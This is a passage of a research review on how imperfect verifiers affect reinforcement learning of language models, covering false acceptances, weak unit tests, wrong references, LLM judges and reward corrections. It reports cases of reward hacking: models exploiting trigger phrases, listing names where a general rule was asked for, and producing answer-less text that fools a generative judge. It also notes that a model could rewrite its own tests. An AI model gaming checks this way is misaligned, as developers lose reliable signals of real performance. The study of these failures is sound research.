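| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 | Dropped the phrase and learned the task |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 | Repeated the instructions without answering |

Phrases with a positive conditional advantage spread even when they were rare, because they occurred in correct responses that training was reinforcing anyway. Learning plateaued once nearly every response contained the phrase. Frequent phrases with a negative conditional advantage tended to cause collapse, while rarer ones tended to disappear.

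An exploit's initial frequency may matter so much because the model can get the reward either by using the phrase or by answering correctly. Early in training, most responses without the phrase are wrong and get no reward, so a response with it scores above average. This advantage shrinks as the model learns arithmetic, since a correct answer gets the same reward. An exploit that starts out rare may not spread before the model learns to answer correctly.

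Another of their experiments fits this account. When "python" earned the reward only half the time, a correct answer earned twice as much reward on average, and neither model adopted the habit. When "python" earned the reward 80% of the time, Qwen's accuracy began to collapse, then recovered after about 100 steps, though not to the ideal level.

Gupta and Joshi summarise the loss of accuracy as following the product of conditional advantage and initial frequency. The four examples look more like a threshold. The product for "reason step by" is only about twice that for "let me verify", yet one run ended at 0.02 and the other at 0.89.

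To calculate conditional advantage, a developer needs a perfect verifier for a sample of responses and has to know which trigger to look for. Whether training exploits an error also depends on the model. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote "python", so the error tied to that word had no effect on its training. When a checker both rejected correct answers in English and accepted "Certainly", Qwen switched to Chinese and stopped writing "Certainly", and its training was only delayed, while OLMo collapsed completely.

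Some triggers are hard for any model to produce reliably. A checker that accepted wrong answers whenever the response had a certain length mostly delayed learning, because the models did not learn to hit that length consistently. They came closest when the required length was near 300 tokens, about what they would have settled on anyway.

### Training on weak unit tests

The errors on the arithmetic task were artificial. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) studied naturally occurring errors in a test suite that developers use for training. Zhang preregistered the experiment, fixing the main hypotheses and the criteria for judging them before collecting the data.

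Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on 250 MBPP tasks, in two sets of five 400-step runs that differed only in their tests. One set used the original MBPP tests, about three per task. The other replaced them with the extra tests from MBPP+, about 105 per task. Zhang then scored every trained model on 292 held-out tasks, using the extra tests.

The models trained on the original tests earned 8.37 points more reward during training. On the held-out tasks, they were only 0.20 points worse, with a 90% confidence interval from 0.42 points better to 0.74 points worse. Zhang had decided in advance to treat any loss below 1.5 points as acceptable, and the whole interval is within that margin. The weak original tests made training look more successful than it was, but did not measurably damage the models.

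The result is less reassuring than the margin suggests, because the model learned little in either set of runs. Accuracy rose by 2.3 to 2.9 points on held-out MBPP tasks and by about 1.7 points on HumanEval+, which was also held out. A loss of 0.75 points, which the data can't rule out, would be about a third of the average gain. Weak tests might do more harm in a run where the model has more to learn.

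### Locating the errors before training

Zhang also predicted which tasks would reward wrong programs, using an audit that required no training. The untrained model wrote 16 programs for each task, and Zhang ran them on both sets of tests. A task's "leakiness" is the share of programs that fail the extra tests among those that pass the original ones. If 10 programs pass the original tests and 4 of those fail the extra ones, the leakiness is 40%.

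Leakiness predicted where false acceptances would occur during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80, or 0.79 after adjusting for task difficulty. On the 77 tasks that the audit flagged, 45.9% of rewarded programs failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the others. Zhang calculates that repairing the tests of the worst 18 tasks would remove about half of the false acceptances. The audit is least reliable on hard tasks, where perhaps one program in 16 passes the original tests, so a leakiness of zero is weak evidence that the tests are sound.

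Failing the extra tests does not prove that a program is wrong. Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed them and confirmed bugs in 47.6%. Most of the others failed because of faults in the extra tests, inputs that the task didn't allow, mismatched conventions or time limits. The estimate was initially 68.8% and fell as Zhang identified more faulty tests. About 15% of all rewarded programs failed the extra tests, so roughly 7% had confirmed bugs. Results were similar for two other small models.

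| | Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | deepseek-coder-1.3b | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between leakiness and false acceptances in training | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Extra false acceptances on flagged tasks, in points | 43.8 | 45.6 | 34.4 |
| Share of false acceptances with confirmed bugs | 47.6% | 45.4% | 62.8% |

### Why the wrong programs did not spread

Training had some opportunity to reinforce the bugs. In about 12% of the groups in which at least one program passed the original tests, every passing program failed the extra ones, so all the positive advantage went to false acceptances. Yet false acceptances made up about the same share of rewarded programs at the end of training as at the start. On the task that produced the most confirmed bugs, all 55 wrong programs were different, so the model had not settled on a single wrong program that passed. The untrained models also made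 most of the same characteristic mistakes. Zhang concludes that training with the weak tests selected errors the model already made rather than introducing new ones.

The share of false acceptances did not grow in longer runs of 800 steps with the other two models. The result is convincing for the DeepSeek model, but the Llama runs would probably not have revealed a rise of four points.

Two projects that generate better tests for contest problems report that test quality matters more than Zhang's result suggests. *CodeContests+* (2025) trained a model based on Qwen2.5-32B and found that better tests improved its results on LiveCodeBench. *HARDTESTGEN* (2025) likewise reports that better tests can greatly improve coding models trained with reinforcement learning. These findings don't directly contradict Zhang's, because the problems were harder. Better tests can also correct false rejections,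 which were severe for some problems in the original CodeContests. Still, the two papers give a reason not to assume that Zhang's result holds for larger models.

### A shortcut that passes on every question

A checker is easier to exploit when one trick works on every question. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, gave models descriptions of trains, each labelled eastbound or westbound, and asked for a general rule behind the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car". The checker tested only whether the rule labelled every train in the question correctly, so a model could pass by listing the eastbound trains by name. Some models made the list look like a rule about individually named cars.

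Helff and colleagues also tested each response on a copy of the question with all the trains and cars renamed. This distinguishes rules from lists, because a rule about red cars still works on the copy but a list of the old names fails.

Two copies of Olmo-3-7B were then trained for about 500 steps, one with the label checker and the other on renamed questions. The first copy's scores on both tests rose together until about step 250. Its label-checker score then kept rising while its score on renamed questions levelled off, and by the end the two were 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale. The second copy showed almost no gap. The two runs differed only in the checker, which is good evidence that the checker caused the listing, although there was only one run of each kind.

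Helff and colleagues also tested existing models and concluded that only those trained with RLVR take such shortcuts. GPT-5 nano listed trains on 184 of the 250 hardest questions, while GPT-4o never did. But this comparison is weaker evidence, because they had to assume how OpenAI trained its models. Two RLVR-trained models they tested, OLMo-3 7B and 32B, took no shortcuts. OLMo-3.1 32B, which had longer RLVR training, took 13 shortcuts in 1,000 questions. RLVR alone is evidently not enough to produce shortcuts, and the length of training may matter.

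Shortcuts were far more common on hard questions, where models seldom found the rule. The same competition between two ways of earning a reward could explain this, because a shortcut that always passes has a larger advantage when genuine attempts rarely pass.

### Wrong references drawn from a model's own errors

A wrong reference answer does more damage than a weak test because it usually makes the checker reject correct work as well as accept wrong work. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on problems whose references were the model's own wrong answers. Earlier research had found that training on this dataset worked almost as well as training on correct references but, as noted earlier, 16.4% of the answers marked wrong were correct. Zhu and Kang removed these, leaving 12,769 problems.

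After training only on wrong reference answers, the model scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than after training on correct ones, and 8.5 to 10.0 points lower on other competition problems. It did no better than a model rewarded for putting any answer in a box. The drop in score grew with the share of wrong references, from 1.5 points when 10% were wrong to 9.8 when all were.

By contrast, the training reward was on average 149% higher with wrong references than with correct ones, because the wrong references were answers the model already tended to give. Zhu and Kang call this a "confirmation bias loop", in which the model earns easy rewards for its existing mistakes and explores fewer alternatives. When they allowed several attempts per question, the trained model solved fewer problems than the untrained one.

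Since the checker rejected correct answers and accepted some wrong ones, J was negative, and the equation from Rad and colleagues predicts collapse. Yet the trained model did slightly better on single attempts than the untrained one. A likely reason is that the wrong answers had little in common, so learning a wrong answer to one question didn't make the model worse at others. Training could also teach it to box its answers, which helps on every question.

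Random references did more harm, leaving the model 6.7 to 27.8 points less accurate than before training. No sensible reasoning leads to a random number, so only lucky guesses could earn a reward. A single accepted response in a group of 16 has an advantage of +3.87, so each lucky guess would have strongly affected the model.

Zhu and Kang found that natural errors did similar harm to much larger models. They checked 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset that pairs questions in plain English with database queries, and corrected 372 of them (62%). They trained five models, with 32 billion to 685 billion parameters, on the original or the corrected examples. Those trained on the originals were 5.7 to 12.1 points less accurate on an independently corrected test set. This is a severe case because so many references were wrong, but people had made these errors in a widely used dataset.

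### What determines whether an accepted error spreads

Zhang's weak tests and the label checker for trains both accepted wrong responses, but only the label checker's errors spread. This may be because a buggy program passes the tests for one task, while listing passes on every question. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) tested this idea in *Wrong the Same Way* with a model of 101,706 parameters, small enough to calculate the probability of every possible answer.

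Li and colleagues had a model answer 64 single-digit multiplication questions. For each question, the checker accepted the correct answer and exactly one wrong answer. They varied only how many questions shared the same accepted wrong answer, which left the checker's error rate unchanged. Before training, about 12.8% of accepted responses were wrong. When each wrong answer passed on only one question, training reduced that share to 2.5%, and accuracy reached 97.4%. When the same wrong answer passed on all 64 questions, the share was 16.0% after training, and accuracy reached only 84.0%.

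The effect arises because the model uses the same parameters for every question, so rewarding a wrong answer on one question makes it slightly more likely on the others. If the checker rejects the answer there, those updates lower its probability again. Updates from the other 63 questions therefore counteract the reward for an answer that passes on only one, but not for an answer that passes on all of them. The effect disappeared when Li and colleagues gave each question its own copy of the model.

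The size of the effect is uncertain even in this small model. With the shared wrong answer, the final share of wrong responses ranged from 2% to 56% across ten runs. With GRPO, it rose by an average of 66 points. Li and colleagues offer the idea as a hypothesis about why larger studies disagree. It only partly fits Zhang's result, because false acceptances there stayed level instead of declining. By the same reasoning, giving a model access to the test harness is especially dangerous, because a model that can rewrite its tests can pass every task with the same trick.

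Whether an error that spreads also reduces correct work is a separate matter. Moya and colleagues derive the condition for verifiers that accept all correct responses. Let q be the share of responses that the verifier accepts and h the share of accepted responses that are wrong. The share of all responses that are correct is then q(1 − h), and it falls during training whenever

q × (rate of increase of h) > (1 − h) × (rate of increase of q)

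If acceptance rises from 50% to 60% while the wrong share of accepted responses rises from 10% to 30%, the reward improves, but the share of all responses that are correct falls from 45% to 42%. In Zhang's experiment, the wrong share of accepted programs stayed near 15%, so correct programs became more common as acceptance rose. In the "python" runs, the wrong share of accepted responses approached 100%, and almost no correct answers remained.

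The two things to examine in any false acceptance are therefore how common it is initially and whether it displaces correct work, and the evidence on both is uneven. Egashira and colleagues found the contrast between plateau and collapse across three random seeds, three training algorithms and in a model with 32 billion parameters, but only on one arithmetic task with errors they had designed. Wrong reference answers harmed even the largest models tested. The evidence that weak unit tests do little damage comes only from models of up to 1.5 billion parameters writing short programs, and the direct evidence on errors shared between questions comes from a toy model. Li and colleagues point out that nobody has yet estimated how widely the accepted errors in the larger studies are shared.

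## Can a second verifier or a corrected update repair the errors, and at what cost?

A second verifier can recover many of the correct answers that rules reject. In two studies it raised average scores by two to three points and increased training time by 6% to 26%. But the second verifier is usually a language model, and the model being trained can learn to produce outputs that it wrongly accepts. Corrections to the training update avoid this risk, but they cannot identify which verdicts were wrong.

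### The running cost of rules

Xu and colleagues used 128 questions per training step with eight responses to each, so each step needs 1,024 verdicts. If every check reached a five-second time limit, checking would take 85 minutes with one worker process, or 102 seconds with 50. Huang and colleagues used 1,024 questions per step, so their worst case is eight times as long, or almost 14 minutes with 50 workers.

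Few checks come near the five-second limit. Comparing two short strings takes well under a millisecond, so one worker can do all 1,024 comparisons in about a second. Symbolic comparison is usually quick too, but it occasionally hangs, and the step can't finish until its slowest check does. If ten checks time out, the step takes at least five seconds, even with 50 workers.

Unit tests take longer because each one runs the program. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* uses LiveCodeBench data with an average of 2.6 public tests per problem and 40 in the full suite. Checking 1,024 programs can take about 2,700 runs with the public tests or about 41,000 with the full suite. At a tenth of a second per run, the full suite would take 68 minutes on one worker, or 82 seconds on 50. A suite can stop at the first failure, so wrong programs take less time to check, and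 checking time rises as the model improves.

For comparison, one of Xu and colleagues' training runs took 18.71 hours. Their settings imply about 470 steps, or roughly 144 seconds per step for generating responses, checking them and updating the model. Ordinary answer checks take up a small part of that time. If every check in a step timed out, the step would take well over 50% longer, even with 50 workers.

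### Letting a model judge only the rejections

A hybrid verifier accepts a response if the rules accept it, and otherwise asks a language model whether the answer matches the reference. Let a be the share of correct but rejected responses that the model accepts, and b the share of wrong, rejected responses that it accepts. Then

hybrid TPR = TPR + (1 − TPR) × a

hybrid FPR = FPR + (1 − FPR) × b

Neither added term can be negative. The hybrid is therefore at least as complete as the rules alone, but no sounder, because the model cannot overturn an acceptance by the rules.

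The rule-based verifier in the earlier example has a TPR of 86% and an FPR of 1%. Adding a model that accepts 60% of the correct responses the rules reject (a) and 5% of the wrong ones (b) raises TPR to 94.4% and FPR to 6.0%, so J rises from 0.85 to 0.88. Because the rules reject 14% of correct responses and 99% of wrong ones, J improves only if a is more than about seven times b.

Huang and colleagues paired Math-Verify with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model not specially trained to judge answers. On their fixed set of responses, average recall rose from 92.9% to 95.7% and precision fell from 99.5% to 98.0%, so the share of accepted responses that were wrong nearly quadrupled. Precision was 95.4% on the hardest of the four sets, although they write that the hybrid keeps it above 98%. Used alone, the small model accepted only 76% of correct responses, partly because it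 reasoned excessively about easy cases, so the hybrid relies on the rules to accept many correct responses that the model would reject.

The design also limits the number of calls to the model. With the example's error rates, the rules send 927 of 1,024 responses to the model when 10% of responses are correct, and 492 when 60% are.

A developer who worries more about false acceptances than false rejections can require both verifiers to accept. If their errors are independent, the false positive rates multiply, so 1% and 5% become 0.05%, but every correct response then has two chances to be rejected. Requiring both may suit training methods that give rare successes extra weight, because a single false acceptance on a hard question has an outsized effect in them. *MaxRL with Imperfect Reward Signals on Countdown* (Budianu and Bejar) studies one such method, MaxRL, which weights an accepted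 response by the ratio of rejected to accepted responses. If the verifier accepts one response in eight, that ratio is 7, whereas the response's advantage in GRPO would be 2.65.

### One false rejection in a group of eight

Suppose three of eight responses are correct and the rules reject one of them because of its format. The table shows how the GRPO advantages change.

| Response | Correct? | Advantage with a perfect verifier | Advantage with one false rejection |
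|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Yes | +1.29 | +1.73 |
| 3 | Yes, but the rules reject it | +1.29 | −0.58 |
| 4 to 8 | No | −0.77 | −0.58 |

Training now makes the third response less likely, as it does the five wrong ones. If it had been the only correct response, a perfect verifier would have given it an advantage of +2.65. A verifier that wrongly rejects it would give all eight responses a reward of zero, so the question would provide no training signal.

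Xu and colleagues found that such lost questions are common early in training. They trained models with Prime Verifier's verdicts, then had two larger language models relabel the saved responses. Prime Verifier had accepted no response to about 50% of the questions, but after relabelling only 35% had no correct response. In a batch of 128 questions, the difference is about 19 per step that could have contributed to training but did not. The gap narrowed later in training. By the end, about half of all questions had produced at least one false rejection.

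### Training with a hybrid verifier

Xu and colleagues built TinyV, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, to recover these responses with little computation. It rechecks the answers that Prime Verifier rejects. They fine-tuned it on 159,000 examples, half with correct answers and half with wrong ones. TinyV reads the question, the reference answer and the answer being checked, then outputs only "True" or "False". The table compares models trained with and without it.

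| Test | Qwen2.5-7B, rules | Qwen2.5-7B, with TinyV | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rules | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with TinyV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HardVerify-Math | 58.6% | 68.7% | 62.7% | 69.1% |
| MATH-500 | 72.4% | 73.4% | 79.8% | 80.8% |
| AMC | 44.6% | 43.4% | 48.2% | 53.0% |
| OlympiadBench | 31.7% | 32.4% | 38.0% | 37.0% |
| Average | 51.8% | 54.5% | 57.2% | 60.0% |

Most of the average gain comes from HardVerify-Math, a set of 250 questions that Xu and colleagues chose because Prime Verifier had wrongly rejected an answer to each. Without it, the average gain is 0.2 points for the first model and 1.6 for the second. Judging by the scores, the AMC test has only 83 questions, so the second model's gain there is four more correct answers. Xu and colleagues also trained on questions already known to produce false rejections, where a second verifier can correct the most errors. A developer with an ordinary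 mixture of questions should expect a smaller gain.

TinyV added about 6% to the time per step, or roughly eight seconds. A version that wrote out an analysis before its verdict gave similar results, but the run took 53.73 hours instead of 18.71.

Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on the DeepScaleR questions, once with Math-Verify alone and once with the hybrid verifier. The average score over six mathematics benchmarks was 41.0% before training, 55.0% with the rules alone and 57.3% with the hybrid. The hybrid's largest gain over the rules was on AIME 2024, from 15.3% to 20.4%. Training with the hybrid took 25.7% longer because the judging model wrote out its reasoning. A run took about three days on 32 GPUs, so the second verifier added about 15 to 19 hours.

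Spending that time on more training with the rules would probably not have had the same effect, because the gap between the two runs did not close as training continued. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* likewise found that extra computation did not make up for verifier errors. The gain of 2.3 points is large given that the verifier's recall on these questions rose by only about three points. The clustering of errors may explain this. If the rules reject every correct answer to certain questions, the model learns nothing from those questions, and a slightly more complete verifier lets it start learning from them.

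### When training exploits the second verifier

Huang and colleagues then tried to improve the judge by fine-tuning the same small reasoning model on about 20,000 of its own judgements that agreed with GPT-4o's. On responses that Math-Verify had rejected, its recall rose from 49% to 62% and its precision from 68% to 73%. They also tested general-verifier, a fine-tuned judge from another team. Each row of the table shows the rules combined with a different second verifier. The first two score columns are averages over the six mathematics benchmarks, and the last is accuracy on GPQA-Diamond science questions.

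| Second verifier | Trained on DeepScaleR | Trained on Skywork-OR1 | Trained on general science |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0% | 58.7% | 41.4% |
| Small reasoning model, not fine-tuned | 57.3% | not tested | not tested |
| The same model, fine-tuned | 55.6% | 55.5% | 35.9% |
| general-verifier | 57.0% | 60.6% | 45.0% |

The fine-tuned judge did better on fixed data but worse in training. On DeepScaleR, the training reward jumped after about 450 steps, while the reward that GPT-4o would have given fell steeply. The model being trained had learned to submit text that contained no answer but was accepted by the judge. The rules correctly rejected this text, but the hybrid accepted it because of the judge. In the formula above, b had risen far beyond its value on the fixed data.

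The same thing happened on the other two training sets, after about 400 and 200 steps. On general science, the model ended up slightly below the 36.4% it scored before training. All these scores come from the best checkpoint of each run, so they understate the collapse.

The reward from another judge, xVerify-3B, stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout training on DeepScaleR, and accuracy on AIME 2024 reached 21.7%. xVerify-3B is a discriminative verifier, so it gives its verdict directly, whereas the generative judges in the table write out their reasoning first. Huang and colleagues suggest that misleading text can steer a generative judge's reasoning before it reaches a verdict, a step that a discriminative verifier skips.

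They recommend discriminative judges for this reason, but the training evidence is only one run, with a judge that was twice as large as the exploited one and trained on different data. Like the exploited judge, general-verifier is generative and fine-tuned, but it produced good results on all three training sets.

In a separate test with text designed to fool the judges, general-verifier accepted up to 28.5% of one kind of attack, while xVerify-3B accepted at most 1.1% on the main kinds. The small reasoning model was also easy to fool before fine-tuning, yet the model being trained did not exploit it. Huang and colleagues suspect that the model being trained was too weak to find the flaw. This fits the evidence from injected errors, where training could reinforce an exploit only if the model already produced it sometimes. A judge that was not exploited in training with one model may therefore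 be exploited by a stronger one.

### Correcting the reward

A developer can also keep the verifier's verdicts unchanged and change how training uses them. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes two such methods, backward and forward correction. Both treat the verifier's errors as random.

Backward correction replaces each reward with one that is right on average. If r is 1 for an accepted response and 0 for a rejected one, El Mansouri and colleagues write it as

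corrected reward = (r − FPR) / J

With a TPR of 86% and an FPR of 1%, an accepted response receives 1.165 and a rejected one −0.012. Correct responses then average 1 (0.86 × 1.165 − 0.14 × 0.012) and wrong ones average 0 (0.01 × 1.165 − 0.99 × 0.012), as they would with a perfect verifier. But the formula does not identify individual mistakes, so the third response in the group of eight would still be penalised.

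This correction has no effect in ordinary GRPO, which subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the standard deviation. Shifting every reward by the same amount and dividing by J therefore leaves the advantages unchanged. To avoid this, El Mansouri and colleagues also change the divisor. One version of their method uses Dr. GRPO, which subtracts the mean but does not divide by the standard deviation. The other divides by an estimate of the standard deviation that rewards from a perfect verifier would have had.

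In the Dr. GRPO version, the correction amounts to dividing every advantage by J. The uncorrected update, as El Mansouri and colleagues prove, already points in the right direction on average but is too small by a factor of J. When one pair of error rates covers the whole dataset, as in their experiments, a developer could get the same update by raising the learning rate and weakening the KL penalty in proportion. Both methods restore the balance between reward and KL penalty that random errors upset.

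The GRPO version can penalise a response too heavily when the group is small. Suppose the verifier accepts seven of eight responses. At the example's error rates, false rejections alone would produce about one rejection, so the estimated standard deviation is close to zero. The rejected response, which is probably correct, then receives an advantage of about −17 instead of −2.65. El Mansouri and colleagues set a minimum for the estimate, and the size of the penalty in such groups depends on that minimum.

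They tested the Dr. GRPO version by flipping verdicts at known rates.

| Model and benchmark | J | No flips | Flips, uncorrected | Flips, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 0.7 | 74.3% | 69.4% | 71.2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 0.1 | 74.3% | 48.4% | 56.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 0.7 | 65.7% | 59.8% | 71.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH | 0.3 | 52.2% | 24.9% | 31.6% |

The correction helped in every row, but when errors were frequent it recovered only a quarter to a third of the loss. Llama-3.2-1B did better with corrected errors than with no errors, which El Mansouri and colleagues attribute to a regularising effect. In more realistic tests, where the rewards came from learned reward models with unknown error rates, the Dr. GRPO correction added 2.3 to 6.7 points on GSM8K and 0.1 to 1.5 points on a programming benchmark.

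Some of these differences may be chance. El Mansouri and colleagues also trained models using GRPO with backward correction alone, which by their own argument leaves every advantage unchanged and so makes the update mathematically identical to the uncorrected one. Yet accuracy was 3.7 points lower than without the correction with one reward model, and 0.8 points higher with the other. The drop more likely reflects variation between runs, although they interpret it as evidence that the divisor also needs correcting. The full correction gained 2.7 and 2.8 points in the same experiment, which is within that variation.

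The method also needs both error rates. To estimate them, El Mansouri and colleagues set aside 20% of the training questions, about 1,500 for GSM8K, and made half of the answers wrong by changing numbers in them. A verifier's error rate on these artificial mistakes may differ from its error rate on a model's own. The number of labelled examples needed grows quickly as the verifier gets worse. By their bound, about 1,200 correct and 1,200 wrong answers are enough to estimate J to within 10% when J is 0.85, but when J is 0.1 the bound rises to about 88,000 of each. The estimate is also fixed before training, while systematic errors change as the model learns.

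Forward correction needs only the false rejection rate. It reweights the terms of the update so that their average points in the right direction. For example, it can give accepted responses a weight of 1 − TPR and rejected ones a weight of −TPR. With a TPR of 86% and an FPR of 1%, these weights are +0.14 and −0.86. The average weight is then 0.86 × 0.14 − 0.14 × 0.86 = 0 for correct responses and 0.01 × 0.14 − 0.99 × 0.86 = −0.85 for wrong ones, so training shifts probability from wrong responses to correct ones. A different FPR would change the size of this shift but not its direction.

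Cai and colleagues report that both corrections improved on uncorrected training across their mathematical models and benchmarks, and that the forward correction stayed stable under heavier noise. They estimate the false rejection rate during training by having a small language model recheck the rules' rejections. This is close to a hybrid verifier, but the model's verdicts set a single rate instead of the reward for each response, so fooling the model should earn less reward. Neither correction can help with a question on which the rules reject every correct answer, because the rules' verdicts then do not distinguish correct responses from wrong ones.

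### Learning only from rejections

*Negative-Only Policy Optimization* requires no error rates. It assumes instead that a rejected response is almost certainly wrong, while an accepted one may be right or wrong. For each group of 16 responses, the method works as follows:

1. It lowers the probability of each rejected response.
2. It eases off once a response has become much less likely than it was under the original model.
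3. It never rewards an accepted response directly, but it multiplies the whole update by the share of the group that the verifier accepted.

The third step scales the update because a rejection identifies a response to avoid without supplying a better one. If the verifier rejects all 16 responses, the update is zero. Without the scaling, the method would make its largest updates on questions where the verifier accepted none of the model's responses.

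The main experiments trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on programming, logic and mathematics problems with incomplete checks, such as a few public tests. The negative-only method averaged 52.9% on Pass@16 with the smaller model and 52.1% with the larger one, compared with 48.9% and 48.3% for GRPO. The models were tested on the same problems they trained on, although training used only the incomplete checks. The negative-only method also did better on new problems after training on CodeContests, where the smaller model averaged 29.5% on three other programming sets, compared with 23.3% with GRPO.

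The advantage depends on being allowed many attempts, as these results for Qwen3-4B show.

| Benchmark and attempts | Before training | GRPO | Negative-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests, 1 | 25.0% | 37.2% | 26.9% |
| CodeContests, 16 | 41.2% | 43.8% | 50.5% |
| CodeContests, 512 | 51.1% | 48.5% | 67.0% |
| LiveCodeBench, 1 | 26.0% | 29.4% | 25.3% |
| LiveCodeBench, 16 | 34.4% | 36.2% | 39.6% |
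| LiveCodeBench, 512 | 42.3% | 41.7% | 50.9% |

With a single attempt, GRPO did better than the negative-only model on both benchmarks, and on LiveCodeBench the negative-only model did slightly worse than the untrained one. Negative-only training suits a developer who can generate many programs and select among them with a stronger check, but not one whose users see only the first answer.

It also needs a verifier that catches many of the wrong responses. On OlympiadBench, each model judged its own solutions and caught only 9% to 13% of the wrong ones. Scores were 0.9 points higher than with GRPO for one model and 0.5 points lower for the other. Long training can make the output increasingly random, so the experiments ran for at most 150 steps and used the last checkpoint before this happened.

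Answer checkers mostly fail the method's central requirement that rejected responses be wrong. Many of the responses they reject are correct, especially when the model is strong, so much of the training in a method that learns only from rejections would suppress correct responses. Unit tests meet the requirement better, but only if they are valid. The paper reports that every program rejected by the public tests was wrong, but this is true by definition, because it counts a program as correct only if it passes the full suite, which includes the public tests. The result therefore can't show whether a public test is overspecified and rejects valid programs.

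### Asking only for answers that are easy to check

A developer can avoid many of these errors by training only on questions whose answers simple rules can check. Developers often use questions with whole-number answers, as in the 17,000 problems used to train DAPO-Qwen-32B. Comparing two integers exactly requires no algebra and almost no compute, and integers have few equivalent forms for the checker to miss.

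This rules out formulas, intervals, sets of solutions, matrices, answers in words and proofs. Developers can convert some of these questions, but the conversion can weaken the check. A question with the answer 3/4 might ask for the sum of the numerator and denominator, which is 7, but a model that wrongly arrives at 2/5 would also answer 7. The earlier question about the points where a polygon's diagonals cross could ask for the number of points in a ten-sided polygon, which is 210, but a model could find that by counting, without deriving the general formula.

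Xu and colleagues provide some evidence of how much the restriction lowers accuracy. They trained the same two models on 5,000 DeepScaleR questions with easily checked answers, such as plain numbers and simple expressions. Qwen2.5-7B then scored 53.0% on HardVerify-Math, compared with 58.6% after training on harder-to-check questions with rules alone and 68.7% after training on them with TinyV. The corresponding scores for Qwen2.5-Math-7B were 55.8%, 62.7% and 69.1%.

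Answer format may not explain the whole gap, because the two training sets came from different sources and half of HardVerify-Math comes from Big-Math, which also supplied the harder-to-check training questions. On the other tests, models trained on the restricted set did about as well as those trained on the other sets, and sometimes better. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored highest on AMC, at 56.6%, after training on the easily checked questions. Most standard benchmarks also ask for answers that are easy to check, so a developer relying on them could miss the weakness that HardVerify-Math showed.

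## How can a verifier be tested before and during use?

Before use, a developer can run a verifier on responses that people have labelled correct or wrong. During use, the developer can recheck a sample of its verdicts with a more trusted verifier. Both tests are needed in training because the best evidence so far suggests that testing beforehand can predict the kind of failure but not how much damage it will do.

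### What a labelled test set must contain

A test set needs three kinds of response:

- **Correct answers in varied forms.** Meaning-preserving rewrites of reference answers supply many of these cheaply, but they miss differences in wording that only real responses contain.
- **Plausible wrong answers.** Almost any program rejects 3 when the answer is 79. Better tests include numbers that are off by one, dropped minus signs, incomplete solution sets and equations copied from the question.
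- **Responses from the model that the verifier will score or train.** A checker can handle one model's style well and fail on another's.

*Fuzzing*, or automatically generating many unusual inputs, can find wrong answers that a developer would not think of. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) recommends fuzzing a verifier before training and comparing a permissive version with a stricter one. Responses that only the permissive version accepts are worth inspecting by hand, because either the strict version has rejected a correct answer or the permissive one has a loophole.

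The labels used to test a verifier must not come from that verifier. For *VerifyBench*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) had two annotators label each response and a third person review the labels. They also wrote rules for awkward cases, such as marking a response wrong if it derives the right result but states a different final answer.

### How many wrong responses are enough?

Suppose a verifier rejects every wrong response in a test. Its FPR may still be above zero. If the rate is f, the chance of rejecting n independent wrong responses in a row is (1 − f)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of f that makes this chance 5%:

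f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* derives the exact formula for small clinical trials in which no patient suffers a particular side effect. Drug safety researchers call the approximation the rule of three.

| Wrong responses tested, none accepted | 95% upper bound on FPR |
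|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Bounding FPR at 1% therefore takes about 300 wrong responses if the verifier accepts none of them, or about 470 if it accepts one. Even 1% may be too high for some uses. As calculated earlier, when only 1% of a model's responses are correct, a verifier with this FPR accepts more wrong responses than correct ones.

Only wrong responses count towards n. If a strong model gets 970 of 1,000 test questions right, the test contains only 30 wrong responses, and a verifier that rejects all 30 could still have an FPR of 9.5%. Precision can be high on such a test even when the FPR is also high. A verifier that accepted all 970 correct responses and 3 of the 30 wrong ones would have a precision of 99.7% and an FPR of 10%. The developer needs to add more wrong responses, by using harder questions or weaker models, or by deliberately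 altering responses.

The rule also applies to subgroups, such as the patients of different ages discussed in *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. A bound on the average FPR is a weak guide to the FPR for any one kind of answer. The cascade in Xin's audit accepted every off-by-one answer to questions with large reference answers, and a test set without such questions would not reveal this. Bounding FPR at 1% for each of ten kinds of answer takes about 3,000 wrong responses.

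Several responses to the same question are worth less than the same number of responses to different questions, because their errors tend to occur together. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, measured this using 24,998 groups of eight responses. If ρ is the correlation between errors and k is the number of responses per question, the effective sample size per question is

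k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

With k = 8 and the measured ρ of 0.53, eight responses to the same question carry as much information as 1.7 independent ones. So 300 wrong responses from about 38 questions are equivalent to only 64 independent ones, which raises the upper bound on FPR from 1% to nearly 5%. This is a rough estimate because Xin's correlation covers both false positives and false negatives. Taking one wrong response from each of 300 questions avoids the correlation between responses to the same question.

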